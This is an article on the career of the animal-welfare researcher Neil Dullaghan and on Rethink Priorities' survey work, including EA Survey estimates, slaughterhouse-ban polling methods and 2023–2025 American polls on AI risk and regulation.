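# Neil Dullaghan: career and research at Rethink Priorities

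## Education, early jobs and the posts he has held

Neil Dullaghan is a political scientist who works on the welfare of farmed animals. He is a Senior Program Officer at the Effective Altruism Animal Welfare Fund, which makes grants to help animals. From 2018 to 2025 he did research at Rethink Priorities, a non-profit think tank that studies animal welfare, global health, AI and other causes and also runs surveys. His work there includes survey reports on who effective altruists are, a test of American support for a slaughterhouse ban, a tally of failed forecasts about cultured meat, and long studies of European animal law, on which he has since written a book.

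Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways to do the most good. Its members compare charities, careers and causes by how much good each extra dollar or hour is likely to do. In *Rethink Priorities Plans for 2019*, Hurford and Davis (2018) estimated that the movement was directing hundreds of millions of dollars and millions of hours of work a year.

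### Studies and first jobs

Dullaghan has a BA in International Relations from Dublin City University, an MPhil in European Politics and Society from Oxford and a PhD in Political and Social Science from the European University Institute, a graduate university near Florence. He lists the degrees without years and does not name his thesis subject in any version of his biography. Rethink Priorities still listed him as a PhD candidate in December 2019, so he finished the doctorate while working there.

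Before 2018 he held shorter posts, working as a research assistant at Oxford several times and as Strategy Associate at The Decision Lab, a behavioural science think tank. He was also political data manager at WeVoteUSA, an online platform for voters, while it took part in Fast Forward's accelerator for technology non-profits.

Dullaghan also volunteered for Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities for donors, and for at least one other charity. While he was at Rethink Priorities, he named the other as Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to start new charities, but his latest biography instead lists Charity Science Health, which worked on global poverty. The evidence is stronger for Charity Entrepreneurship, because Hurford and Davis wrote in 2018 that he was volunteering there, though he may have helped both.

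The fullest account of how he came to effective altruism dates from December 2019, when Rethink Priorities staff answered questions on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion board. One answer is almost certainly his, because its writer mentions a friend at Oxford and positions at both Animal Charity Evaluators and Charity Entrepreneurship, and nobody else on the staff list had that history. The friend gave him *Doing Good Better*, William MacAskill's 2015 introduction to the movement. He read it cover to cover on a trip the following week, filled it with notes and gave it back. Little changed over the next few years, though he began donating with cost-effectiveness in mind. He applied for the two charity positions when he had a lot of free time and was "casting a very wide net". Meeting members of the community in person, at Charity Entrepreneurship and at his first EA conference, changed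 his mind about it. He added that he was unsure how accurate this story was.

Hurford and Davis ran a large hiring round for Rethink Priorities in 2018 and took on seven researchers, including Dullaghan and two others as Junior Research Analysts. Neither Dullaghan nor his employers explain how he heard of the opening. Davis had co-founded Charity Science Health, Hurford sat on the board of Animal Charity Evaluators, and their first recruit, David Moss, also worked for Charity Entrepreneurship, so a volunteer in those charities would easily have heard of it.

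### Rethink Priorities

Peter Wildeford, who then wrote as Peter Hurford, and Marcus A. Davis founded Rethink Priorities in January 2018 as a project of a larger group, Rethink Charity. Its researchers mostly advise donors and charities that run programmes for people or animals, rather than running programmes themselves. When Dullaghan joined, it had a team of ten and a budget of $447,000 for 2019. Five years after its founding, it expected to have 75 employees soon. Davis (2025) put the core budget for 2026 at $7.5 million, for departments that cover global health and development, animal welfare, surveys and data analysis, and "worldview investigations", which covers questions such as how to compare one cause with another or whether an AI system could be conscious.

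At the end of 2019, Dullaghan was still a Junior Research Analyst at Rethink Priorities. Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, later introduced him as a Senior Researcher in a video interview. The video must date from the end of 2021 or later, since its reading list includes an article from that November. He was a Senior Research Manager in the animal welfare department by 6 September 2023, when the podcast How I Learned to Love Shrimp published its interview *Neil Dullaghan on the importance of influencing EU policy*. As a manager, he supervised junior staff and defended their work. When readers criticised a summer fellow's report on wild animals, for example, Dullaghan answered them. One objection was that birds saved from wind turbines might later die more painfully. He agreed that the report could have been more open about this uncertainty,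 but replied that the birds would also live longer, which must be weighed too.

In his current biography, Dullaghan places all seven years from 2018 to 2025 in the animal welfare team, which oversimplifies the first two. The 2018 and 2019 staff lists give only names and titles, not teams. Of the twelve posts he published on the EA Forum between February 2019 and June 2020, eight report on the EA Survey, a recurring questionnaire on who effective altruists are, what they give and which causes they favour. The other four are a survey of people who organise local EA groups, a survey on the influence of Rethink Priorities' own research, an essay on democracy and an evaluation of a donation service. None of the twelve is about animals, but every post listed on the forum after them concerns animals or meat substitutes, starting with his first two reports on European animal law, both published on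 17 August 2020.

His published output was therefore unusual for Rethink Priorities, which spent 80% of its working time on animals in 2019. Rethink Priorities (2020) reported 72% for the following year, against 9% for research on the EA movement. But publication dates lag behind the work. Dullaghan mentions small exploratory studies of slaughterhouse bans that he and his colleagues ran in 2019 and chose not to rely on, and the two reports on European law must have been in preparation for some time before August 2020. Most likely, he was a generalist in a team too small for departments and specialised in farmed animals as it grew.

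Two of the early pieces show his training. The essay on democracy, listed on Rethink Priorities' *Neil Dullaghan* page, is about deliberation, in which members of the public weigh evidence and argue before they reach a view. He and his co-writers found evidence that deliberation encourages reasoning from facts, changes people's opinions and, under certain conditions, gets them to think about the long term. Its political weakness was that governments had seldom given such bodies any binding say. The evaluation concerned RC Forward, a service that passes Canadians' donations on to EA charities. It had moved 4.4 million Canadian dollars, about 3.3 million US dollars. It was harder to tell how much of that money donors would have given anyway, and the estimated increase in donations ranged from 11% to 500%, with a best guess of 25% to 35%.

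Among Dullaghan's colleagues, David Moss matters most for the survey work. He studied philosophy at Cambridge, does academic research in moral psychology and had worked on the EA Survey for several years before Dullaghan began writing up its results. Moss is now Principal Research Director, and his page on the Rethink Priorities website lists a poll of American opinion on AI, while Dullaghan's page lists no AI polls. Jamie Elsey and Willem Sleegers were also survey researchers there, and Elsey helped carry out the 2023 AI polls. William McAuliffe's research was closer to Dullaghan's own. He and Adam Shriver studied how the severity of an animal's pain compares in importance with its duration, and Dullaghan later cited their work when explaining how the Animal Welfare Fund thinks about suffering.

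### The Animal Welfare Fund

Dullaghan became a part-time manager of the fund in 2022 and held both jobs for about three years. He himself raised the possible conflict of interest. Rethink Priorities had published estimates of how much welfare different species can experience, and the fund was trying them out in its calculations. Dullaghan wrote that, as an employee of the department concerned, he wanted to be careful about bias before the fund adopted the estimates permanently. He also thought they seldom settled a decision. They probably did not differ between species by many orders of magnitude, so the number of animals, the cost and the chance of success usually mattered more.

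After leaving Rethink Priorities in 2025, Dullaghan went full-time at the fund. His title was Senior Fund Manager on the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Neil Dullaghan* page, Program Officer in a later biography, and Senior Program Officer by August 2026. The fund was advertising for Program Officers at several levels of seniority in early 2026, so the changes probably reflect new job titles more than a demotion followed by a promotion.

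Each of the fund's managers scores a proposal from -5, for a grant that would do significant harm, to +5, for the strongest possible endorsement, and the fund averages the scores. Managers approve the proposals with the very highest averages, reject those with the lowest and spend most of their discussion on the ones near the funding threshold, which Dullaghan puts at about 2.5. Any manager can reopen the decision on any other proposal, and managers discuss large grants whatever their score.

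Suppose five managers score three proposals. The first gets +5, +4, +4, +4 and +3, which averages 4.0, and is funded. The second gets +3, +3, +3, +2 and +2, which averages 2.6, just above the bar. The third gets +4 from four managers and -4 from the fifth, who thinks it could backfire. Its average is 2.4, just below the bar, even though four managers scored it higher than anyone scored the second. If the discussion moves the dissenter only from -4 to -3, the third proposal also averages 2.6. One strong objection can therefore block a grant, which is sensible when some grants might do harm, and is also why the fund needs the discussion.

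Managers score a project on its expected gain in welfare, but also on whether it could grow, how it fits into a wider strategy and whether someone else would pay for it anyway. When Dullaghan described this, the fund had no minimum for animals helped per dollar. It was testing several ways to estimate how many animals a project would help per dollar and was making rough calculations compulsory, but he saw the results as aids to intuition and warned against taking them literally.

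For comparison he pointed to estimates for campaigns that press companies to buy cage-free eggs or chicken from better-kept birds. Saulius Šimčikas, a colleague at Rethink Priorities, estimated in 2019 that such campaigns had affected between 10 and 280 animals per dollar from 2005 to 2018. His later, unpublished estimate for 2019 and 2020 was 65 years of chicken life per dollar, two to three times worse than in 2016 to 2018. In 2023 Emily Oehlsen of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of these campaigns, estimated that the next available grant in farmed animal welfare would be about a fifth as cost-effective as the average in Šimčikas's analysis. Dullaghan concluded that many of the campaigns now seeking money probably achieve less per dollar than those of 2019 and 2020. This gives grantmakers a reason to look elsewhere, and the fund has put more effort into Africa, where costs are lower and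 caged hen farming still has room to spread. The fund targets particular practices, such as cages, because its managers have not found a cost-effective way to slow the growth of factory farming as a whole.

The search has become more pressing because the fund has much more to spend. It raised $10 million in 2025, more than in the previous two years combined, and planned to raise and give out at least $20 million in 2026.

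### From an online survey to a population estimate

Much of Dullaghan's research uses the answers of a few hundred or a few thousand internet users to estimate a figure for a whole country. Researchers usually recruit from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys, often for pay. Dullaghan and his colleagues used one such panel, Prolific, for their slaughterhouse study. Many researchers add attention checks, such as an instruction to tick a particular box, and drop people who fail them. They then weight the answers, counting some more than others so that the sample matches the population. In an invented example, graduates make up 70% of a sample but 35% of the country, and 10% of graduates and 20% of everyone else support some ban. The raw result is 13%, and weighting raises it to 16.5%. Dullaghan's team took the true proportions from two large American surveys,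 the American Community Survey and the General Social Survey, and estimated support for a slaughterhouse ban at 15.7%, with a 95% interval of 13% to 18.8%. A method that produces 95% intervals should capture the true figure about 95 times in 100 if the weighted sample behaves like a random one. Opt-in panels are weak on this condition because weighting corrects only for measured traits, such as age and education. If people who join panels differ from their neighbours in some unmeasured way, the estimate can be wrong by more than the interval suggests. The interval also leaves out any effect of the question's wording.

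## Surveys of effective altruists and of support for a slaughterhouse ban

Effective altruism has no membership list, so nobody knows the make-up of the whole population. The people who run the EA Survey therefore cannot weight their sample to correct for who happened to answer, and they have to estimate even how many effective altruists there are.

Dullaghan (2019), in *EA Survey 2019 Series*, described the survey's respondents. Of 2,987 participants, he included 2,513 who said that they broadly subscribed to EA ideas, that the label "effective altruist" fitted them at least loosely, and that their answers were sincere. Their median age was 28. About 71% were men, 87% were white and 46% were vegetarian or vegan. He warned that the survey over-represented people who subscribe to EA media, so these figures describe the respondents more accurately than they describe the movement as a whole.

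He also wrote that year's reports on donations, careers, geography and engagement. Respondents reported giving $16.1 million in 2018, according to the summary on his Rethink Priorities page, and 1.3% of donors gave 57% of it. If those few donors had skipped the survey, the total would have fallen by more than half, while the median donation of $684 would hardly have changed. Most respondents found the movement welcoming, but people who found it unwelcoming were less likely to fill in the survey, which can distort the result.

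### Estimating the size of the movement

A later report in the series, Moss (2020), in *EA Survey 2019 Series*, estimated how many effective altruists there are. His method starts with smaller groups whose size somebody has counted. The survey asked people whether they belonged to such groups, so he could work out what share of each group had answered:

- 613 respondents said they were members of the EA Forum, where 1,522 accounts had viewed at least one post in the six months before May 2020. That is 40%.
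- 907 said they belonged to a local EA group, and organisers put regular attendance at 2,124. That is 43%.
- In an informal poll of staff at three EA organisations, 11 of 28 said they had taken the survey, or 39%.

Moss concluded that the survey had reached about 40% of highly engaged people. In the sample, 926 people placed themselves in the top two of five levels of engagement, which cover activities such as attending an EA conference or working for an EA organisation. Dividing 926 by 0.40 gives an estimated total of 2,315 highly engaged people.

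He had no such comparison for the level below, people who follow EA material and sometimes consider its principles when they give or choose a job. He assumed only that the survey had reached a smaller share of them. His totals imply about 733 respondents at this level. If the survey reached 30% of such people, there were 2,443 of them and 4,758 active effective altruists in all; if it reached 10%, there were 7,330 and 9,645. A simulation that allowed for this uncertainty gave an average total of about 6,500, with a 90% interval of 4,700 to 10,000.

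The figure of 2,315 is therefore based partly on measurement, while the 6,500 depends heavily on a guess. Even the 40% is probably too high, because people who read the forum or attend a local group are more likely to come across the survey than equally committed people who do neither. If so, there were more than 2,315. Moss reached a similar view in January 2022. He thought he had given too much weight to the possibility that highly engaged people in general answered more often than his comparison groups, and he considered the lower estimates of the movement's size less likely than he had suggested. By then he could also compare years, and he estimated that the highly engaged group had grown by around 14%.

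A different comparison group would have given a much larger estimate of the movement's size. In 2018 the survey reached 843 of the 4,400 members of Giving What We Can, or 19%. If it reached the same share of all effective altruists, there were about 13,000 of them. Moss rejected this estimate because many people who pledge part of their income take no other part in the movement. David Denkenberger, who had suggested the comparison, replied that he cared more about what people did than about what they called themselves.

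Moss wrote this estimate and thanked four colleagues, including Dullaghan, for comments. However, Rethink Priorities lists the report on Dullaghan's page as one of his own articles.

### The earlier slaughterhouse surveys

A survey of the American public avoids the problem of the missing register, since the census gives the make-up of the population. It can still go wrong if the question does not measure what the researchers think it does. Dullaghan had this concern about a series of surveys by Sentience Institute, which studies how to end animal farming.

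For the *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017*, Anthis (2017) asked 1,094 American adults how far they agreed with a list of statements. Among those who gave an opinion, 47.4% agreed with "I support a ban on slaughterhouses". Anthis had predicted between 15% and 42%. Later rounds found 44.8% and 49.1%, also excluding people with no opinion. When Dullaghan included them, support was about 39% to 43% across the earlier surveys.

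Those numbers are hard to reconcile with how Americans eat. Only about 1% are vegetarians who report eating no meat. In the same 2017 survey, 97.5% of people with an opinion agreed that eating animals is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to do, yet a slaughterhouse ban would take most of that choice away. But people sometimes vote to ban what they buy. As Dullaghan acknowledged, many Americans who buy eggs from caged hens have voted to ban the cages.

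Norwood and Murray (2018), two agricultural economists at Oklahoma State University, found the result so implausible that they repeated the survey almost exactly in *Food Demand Survey*, and found 47% support for a ban. They then asked the supporters whether they knew that slaughterhouses are where livestock become meat and that without slaughterhouses they could not eat meat, and 27.1% said no. Counting those people as opponents lowers support to about 34% (47% × 0.729).

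Animal Charity Evaluators treated the repeat as "significant validation" of the original survey. Anthis suggested that campaigners might succeed with stronger proposals than they were using, and the research group Animal Ask wrote that the result, if accurate, would support bold ballot initiatives. If the support was not real, such campaigns could waste money and provoke a backlash.

### Why repeating the question was not enough

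The Oklahoma survey was a direct replication, meaning it repeated the original procedure as closely as possible. When the results match, the first result is unlikely to be due to chance, but a fault in the question will affect both surveys equally. *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* (Dullaghan, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a study that uses hair length to measure intelligence, which would find women more intelligent than men every time it was repeated. Similarly, between 2% and 6% of Americans call themselves vegetarian but also report eating meat, so a survey that asks people whether they are vegetarian will overcount vegetarians every time.

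He therefore wanted a conceptual replication, which means using a different procedure to test for the same effect. If nearly half of Americans truly want to ban slaughterhouses, many of them should still say so when asked in a different way.

Dullaghan suspected several problems with the original wording. One was acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever statement one is shown. A person who agrees with everything will support both the ban and the right to eat meat. Researchers can check for this by reversing some statements, but Anthis had mostly avoided reversals so as not to confuse people, and wrote that this might have been a mistake. Respondents may also have wanted to look kind, or have used the question to express disapproval of how farms treat animals without wanting a ban.

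He also thought that more than 27.1% of supporters had misunderstood. Norwood and Murray had in effect asked people to admit that they had just endorsed something without understanding it, and it is easier to claim to have understood. A better check would ask a question that people can answer correctly only if they have understood.

### What Dullaghan tested

He reported two online surveys of Americans recruited through Prolific in 2022. Respondents read that some members of Congress were proposing to make slaughterhouses illegal, with a short explanation of what a slaughterhouse is. They then read an argument for the ban, which said that killing animals is wrong and that no way of killing them for meat is humane. The argument against it was that people have a right to eat meat, that current practices are humane and keep meat affordable, and that the law can prevent cruelty without a ban.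 Respondents could support the proposal, oppose it or say they did not know.

The July survey was an experiment with 700 people. Half of them had to explain their answer, which might make them think harder. In August and September, another 2,698 people who had passed honesty and attention checks answered the question, and all of them had to explain their answers.

| Group | Support, weighted (95% interval) | Oppose, weighted | Don't know, weighted | Support, unweighted |
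|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, no explanation (350) | 20.4% (11.0–34.7) | 62.7% | 16.9% | 16.5% |
| July, explanation (350) | 7.9% (4.3–14.0) | 75.3% | 16.9% | 11.5% |
| August–September, explanation (2,698) | 15.7% (13.0–18.8) | 67.7% | 16.6% | 16.6% |

The team preregistered the experiment, recording the design and analysis before collecting the data. Mellor, Corker and Whaley write in *Preregistration templates as a new addition to the evidence-based toxicology toolbox* that preregistration discourages researchers from switching to a more flattering outcome or leaving results unreported. Readers could not check the plan at first because the team had accidentally left it under embargo, but Dullaghan said he expected it to be public within days. Anthis had also preregistered his survey, but preregistration does not protect against a badly worded question.

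### How strong the evidence is

Dullaghan reported the gap between the two halves of the July sample without a significance test, so the calculations here are new and not his. In the unweighted data, 16.5% of one half and 11.5% of the other supported the ban, a difference of 5 points. Overall support was 14%. If the request for an explanation had no effect, the standard error of the difference would be

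√(0.14 × 0.86 × (1/350 + 1/350)) = 0.0262,

or 2.62 points. The gap is 5 ÷ 2.62 = 1.91 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in one direction or the other, about 6 times in 100. Rounding the percentages to whole people, 58 and 40, puts the ratio at 1.96, so the result is about as borderline as it could be.

The weighted gap is much larger, at 12.5 points, and the published intervals imply a ratio of about 2.2, which passes the threshold. But those intervals are very wide. The interval for the group that did not have to explain is as wide as one from a simple random sample of about 45 people, though 350 took part. This happens when a few respondents from under-represented groups count for many others. A small number of people may therefore account for much of the difference between a 5-point gap and a 12.5-point gap.

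The larger survey casts more doubt on the effect. Everyone in it had to explain their answer, yet unweighted support was 16.6%, almost the same as among people in July who did not have to explain theirs. It was also 5 points higher, or about 2.4 standard errors, than among people in July who answered the same question and were asked to explain. Dullaghan suggested that thinking about poisoned animals may have made people more sympathetic, because the question was part of a long survey about rodent poison. That is plausible, but if the surrounding questions can raise support by as much as the request seemed to lower it, the experiment has not established that explaining one's answer reduces support.

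The fall from the earlier surveys is much more certain, since even the top of the widest interval, 34.7%, is below 39%. It is hard to say what caused the fall because Dullaghan's team changed many things at once. They defined slaughterhouses, described a specific bill, supplied arguments, replaced a scale of agreement with a choice between support and opposition, removed the earlier questions about eating less meat and animals' pain, and used a different panel in a different year. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to randomly assign the old and new wordings within one sample.

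Britton and Norwood (2022), in *Can Identity Theory Improve Survey Design?*, had done this for one of the statements. In a 2019 survey, about half of their respondents saw the original statement, and the rest saw "I support a ban on slaughterhouses and will stop eating meat". Agreement was lower when the statements about bans spelled out such consequences. Shuffling the order of the questions made little difference. They found no acquiescence bias when they reversed everyday statements, such as replacing "I always vote" with "Sometimes I fail to vote", but they did not reverse the statements about animals. Their evidence therefore supports Dullaghan's suspicion that respondents misunderstood the statements more than his suspicion that they agreed automatically.

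Dullaghan got Britton and Norwood's data five days after publishing and added up the answers himself, noting that Norwood had not confirmed the totals. He found that 26.5% agreed with the original statement and 18.2% with the longer one. The first figure is well below the 47.4% of 2017 mostly because Britton and Norwood's scale had a neutral midpoint, which 37% of people chose and which Sentience Institute's scale lacked. Among those who took a side, 42% agreed with the original statement and only 24% with the longer one, so the added words also made a large difference. They included a promise to give up meat beforehand, which someone could decline to make while still wanting a ban.

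### The reply from Sentience Institute

Within hours, Anthis responded to the study, welcoming the data but objecting that the wording favoured opponents of a ban. Their case appealed to freedom of choice, while supporters had only the claim that killing animals is wrong. Sentience Institute had also tried a question with arguments on both sides. There, supporters wanted to ban animal farming and move to plant-based and cultured foods to reduce harm to humans and animals, and opponents wanted to keep providing the meat consumers were used to. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average answer in 2021 was 4.12, somewhat towards a ban. Anthis argued that every wording affects the answer and that none is objectively correct. He thought the surveys and recent ballots, taken together, should move the typical advocate towards more radical approaches.

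Dullaghan disagreed, replying that 16% should encourage only an advocate who had expected almost no support, and that many had been relying on figures more than twice as high. Because well-run surveys differed so much, he advised advocates to test the policy and message they planned to use, and to compare them with moderate alternatives such as labels for cage-free eggs. He also added a section on methods after Anthis asked how the team had recruited and weighted the sample. He did not directly address the average of 4.12.

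Anthis is right that the arguments matter, and Dullaghan himself had listed their wording as a limitation. His version gave supporters two sentences and opponents three, including the disputed claim that current slaughter is humane. Sentience Institute's version made a ban sound like less of a loss by mentioning replacements for meat. But an average of 4.12 does not show how many people would support a law, and in a real campaign voters would hear the meat industry's strongest arguments. Dullaghan's question is probably closer to that than a bare statement is, although 15.7% only estimates support under one set of arguments.

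Support was higher in two actual votes, though neither measure would have ended slaughter. In November 2022, 48% of voters in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, supported a ban on new slaughterhouses within the city, and a Swiss proposal to ban factory farming won 37%. The group behind the Sioux Falls measure said it had no objection to slaughterhouses outside the city, so many who voted for it may just not have wanted one nearby. A reader of the study, writing as Yaman, suggested that people want animals to be treated better but also want to eat meat, so they support a ban they think is aimed at cruelty and oppose it once they see it is aimed at meat. This explanation fits most of these results.

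### Other polls and his collaborators

Dullaghan's Rethink Priorities page also lists two other American polls on farmed animals. In one, 49% opposed a ballot measure to ban feeding insects to farmed animals and 29% supported it, though between 52% and 65% thought that honeybees, ants and termites could feel pain. The other was about live shackling, in which slaughterhouse workers hang conscious chickens upside down by the legs. Clear majorities called it inhumane and said they would change brands to avoid it, or pay more for chicken from plants that use gas instead. His own argument about slaughterhouses is a reason to treat these answers with caution, since people who tell a pollster they would pay more don't have to do so.

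Dullaghan wrote the slaughterhouse report, but others did much of the survey work. He thanked Moss, McAuliffe, Elsey and Sleegers for help that included running the survey, analysing the results and making the charts, but didn't specify who did what. McAuliffe, Moss and Elsey also co-wrote the rodent poison study that included the larger survey, and Dullaghan did not. Moss and Elsey have continued to survey Americans about animals. *Should farmed animal donation appeals de-emphasize diet change?* (Elsey and Moss, 2026) used a survey of about 5,600 adults from early 2025 to study how charities should ask for money to help farmed animals.

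## Rethink Priorities' AI polls and who carried them out

Rethink Priorities published three studies of American opinion on AI in 2023. David Moss and Jamie Elsey led the polling. Neil Dullaghan, who worked in the animal welfare department at the time, is not credited on these studies or on any other known AI poll.

Elsey and Moss (2023) reported the first study, an April poll, in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*. They designed it with William McAuliffe, who also helped to interpret the results. Elsey did the analysis and the charts, and Peter Wildeford and Renan Araujo reviewed the draft. Elsey and Moss (2023) described a second poll, from June, in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, and thanked Wildeford and unnamed external reviewers. The third study, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Moss and Sleegers, 2023), came out in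 August. Moss wrote it and checked Lance Bush's sorting of people's answers into themes, and Willem Sleegers made the charts. Moss and Sleegers thanked Araujo, Wildeford, Kieran Greig and Michael Aird for comments.

Dullaghan may still have helped informally. But the acknowledgements list even people who only commented on a draft, so he would probably be listed if he had contributed substantially. He is unlikely to have been one of June's external reviewers because he was on staff.

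### How the team came to poll on AI

In March 2023, an open letter called on AI developers to pause training their most powerful systems. YouGov polled Americans about the idea and found that a clear majority supported it. Elsey and Moss wanted to know whether that result depended on YouGov's wording, so in April they ran a conceptual replication, the approach Dullaghan had taken to slaughterhouse bans in 2022. They also drew on AI polls by Monmouth University and by Harris and MITRE. Rethink Priorities paid for the April poll.

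The June poll came days after the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by prominent AI researchers and company leaders. The signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

AI was also becoming a larger part of Rethink Priorities' work. Rethink Priorities (2024) projected that it would spend $10.3 million that year, with 38% going to work on advanced AI and 25% to animal welfare. In 2019, it had worked mostly on animals.

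### The April poll

On 14 April 2023, 2,444 American adults on Prolific completed the survey and passed its attention checks. The invitation mentioned only "current attitudes", so people could not sign up because they were interested in AI. Several results differed sharply from those of earlier polls:

| Question | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Earlier poll |
|---|---|---|
| A pause on some AI research | 51% for, 25% against | YouGov: 58–61% for, 19–23% against |
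| A federal regulator for AI, like the Food and Drug Administration | 70% for, 21% against | Monmouth: 55% for, 41% against |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 9% at least moderately likely within 10 years, 22% within 50 years | YouGov: 44% very or somewhat likely, no time limit |
| Overall effect of AI | 48% more good, 31% more harm | Monmouth: 9% more good, 41% more harm |

About 67% of respondents thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people. But 72% worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives, and only 4% chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% who chose nuclear war.

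### How the team estimated national opinion

These percentages are estimates for all American adults. Elsey and Moss produced them by multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which models answers by demographic group and then adds the groups up in their true population shares. In an invented example, 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question:

| Group | Share of country | People in sample | Answered yes | Model's estimate |
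|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger graduates | 15% | 400 | 40% | 40% |
| Younger non-graduates | 35% | 300 | 50% | 50% |
| Older graduates | 20% | 280 | 50% | 50% |
| Older non-graduates | 30% | 20 | 80% | 65% |

The regression comes first. Among graduates, older people are 10 points more likely to say yes than younger people. Among the young, non-graduates are 10 points more likely to say yes than graduates. From those two patterns one would expect about 60% among older non-graduates, but 16 of the 20 in the sample said yes, which is 80%. Twenty people are too few to rely on, so the model settles on a figure in between, here 65%. If the group had 2,000 members, the model would stay much closer to their own answers. (A real model would also adjust the other three groups slightly.)

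Poststratification then multiplies each estimate by the group's share of the country:

0.15 × 40% + 0.35 × 50% + 0.20 × 50% + 0.30 × 65% = 53%.

The raw sample gives 46.6% because it has far too few older non-graduates. Simple weighting raises this to 57.5% by counting 20 people as 30% of the country.

Elsey and Moss grouped people by the combination of their age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, so many groups had few or no members in the sample. They took the population shares from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey and party affiliation from a large election study.

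Like simple weighting, MRP cannot correct for unmeasured differences between panel members and everyone else. Elsey and Moss checked whether internet use was a source of bias by weighting the answers by how often people went online, which barely changed the results. Where infrequent users differed, they tended to be more concerned about AI. Elsey and Moss could not reach people who are never online, about 7% of adults in 2021.

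### Wording and pseudo-opinions

Elsey and Moss suggested that their more neutral wording might explain why they found less support for a pause than YouGov. They told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the open letter, whereas one YouGov version mentioned more than 1,000 signatories. They also said that other technology leaders disagreed. This probably had little effect by itself, since YouGov also included an opposing view in one of its three versions and still found 60% for a pause and 21% against.

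The gap was not mainly due to people who avoided taking a side, either. Among those who took one, 74% supported a pause in that YouGov version, compared with 67% in Rethink Priorities' poll. The two organisations also used different samples, so nobody can say exactly how much the wording mattered. Supporters still outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in every version.

Answers to the question about good and harm were much less stable. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine something hostile, and only 9% expected more good than harm. Monmouth's question about a federal regulator was almost the same as Elsey and Moss's, but support still differed by 15 points. Monmouth had asked 805 people in January, so differences in sample or timing must matter too.

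Because the subject was complicated and new to most respondents, Elsey and Moss warned that some answers might be "pseudo-opinions", made up on the spot in response to the question. One sign of a pseudo-opinion is that it shifts when the question changes. By that test, support for a pause looks fairly solid, but expectations of good and harm do not.

Pollsters can reduce the problem by making it easy not to answer. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization with a podcast, that Pew often offers "Not sure" as an answer to its AI questions and that up to about a fifth of people choose it. In Rethink Priorities' April poll, 4% said they didn't know whether they supported a pause, although another 20% were neutral.

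Elsey and Moss also asked separate questions about daily worry and the likelihood of extinction, which YouGov had combined. YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI might end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. A person might give that answer because extinction seems likely, because it would be terrible, or because they feel anxious about it.

### Three figures for the risk of extinction

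In the June poll of 2,407 adults, 59% agreed with the CAIS statement and 26% disagreed. Respondents also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean estimate was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%.

All three figures can be right because the answers were very unevenly spread. Suppose ten people answer 0, 1, 1, 3, 10, 20, 30, 50, 65 and 80%. The most common answer is 1%, the median is 15% (halfway between the fifth and sixth answers), and the mean is 26%. If the last person says 100% instead of 80%, the mean rises to 28% and the other two figures stay the same. A few very high answers can therefore pull the mean far above what most people answered.

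For this reason, Elsey and Moss recommended showing the whole distribution. They estimated that about 13% of Americans would put the chance of extinction at exactly zero. They also doubted that respondents fully understood what their percentages meant, and expected the answers to depend heavily on how the question was asked. The median of 15% is therefore weak evidence that the typical American really thinks extinction is that likely, especially since most of the public hardly worried about AI.

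### Why some people disagreed

For the August study, the team recruited 1,101 new respondents, asked whether they agreed with the CAIS statement and had them explain why. Bush and Moss then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. An answer could fit several themes:

- 36% said other problems mattered more, often climate change.
- 23.4% did not believe that AI would cause extinction.
- 21.6% said AI was not a threat yet.
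- 8.8% thought people would keep AI under control, and as many mentioned its benefits.
- 5% thought AI was incapable of such harm, for example because it had no feelings.
- 2.9% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

The team did not weight these figures, which describe only the people who disagreed. Moss explained this to a reader who thought the second figure meant that only 23% of the public rejected the risk of extinction. Rethink Priorities' press release, *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), gave 7.9% as the share of people who thought AI was not yet a threat, but that was the share who also said other problems mattered more.

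Many objections were to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, so some of the people who objected might still support action on AI. Moss also cautioned that the reasons people give may be rationalisations. Someone who dislikes the statement for another reason can easily name climate change when asked to explain their view in a survey.

### Later polls

Elsey and Moss continued the work in Pulse, a repeated survey of American attitudes to giving and to several causes. They reported the first wave, of 4,890 adults, in *Pulse 2024* (2024), and the second, of about 5,600 adults in early 2025, in *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (2025). Moss said the team had wanted to run Pulse monthly, which would have shown how opinion reacted to events such as the release of new language models, but changes in funding had reduced it to quarterly.

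The question about daily worry stayed the same, so its results are easier to compare than most. The share who worried at most a little fell from 72% in April 2023 to 68% that June, 60% in 2024 and 56% in early 2025. A random adult from early 2025 would be more worried than one from April 2023 about 59% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if nothing had changed. Most of the rise in worry had happened by the summer of 2024.

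The second wave also tested wording directly. Half of the people who saw statements about AI read one expressing concern about biased algorithms and privacy. The other half read a version that put these problems ahead of more speculative harms. On a scale from -3 to +3, average agreement was 1.4 with the first version and 1.0 with the second. People who worried about bias also tended to think that AI posed a significant danger to humanity. Elsey and Moss concluded that the public is not split, as advocates are, between those who focus on one problem and those who focus on the other.

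Polls from 2026 are harder to compare with those from 2023. Lakshya Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) discussed a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. This is higher than Rethink Priorities' 22% for the next 50 years and much lower than YouGov's 44%, but neither difference shows a trend, because the three polls used different questions and Jain's covered registered voters.

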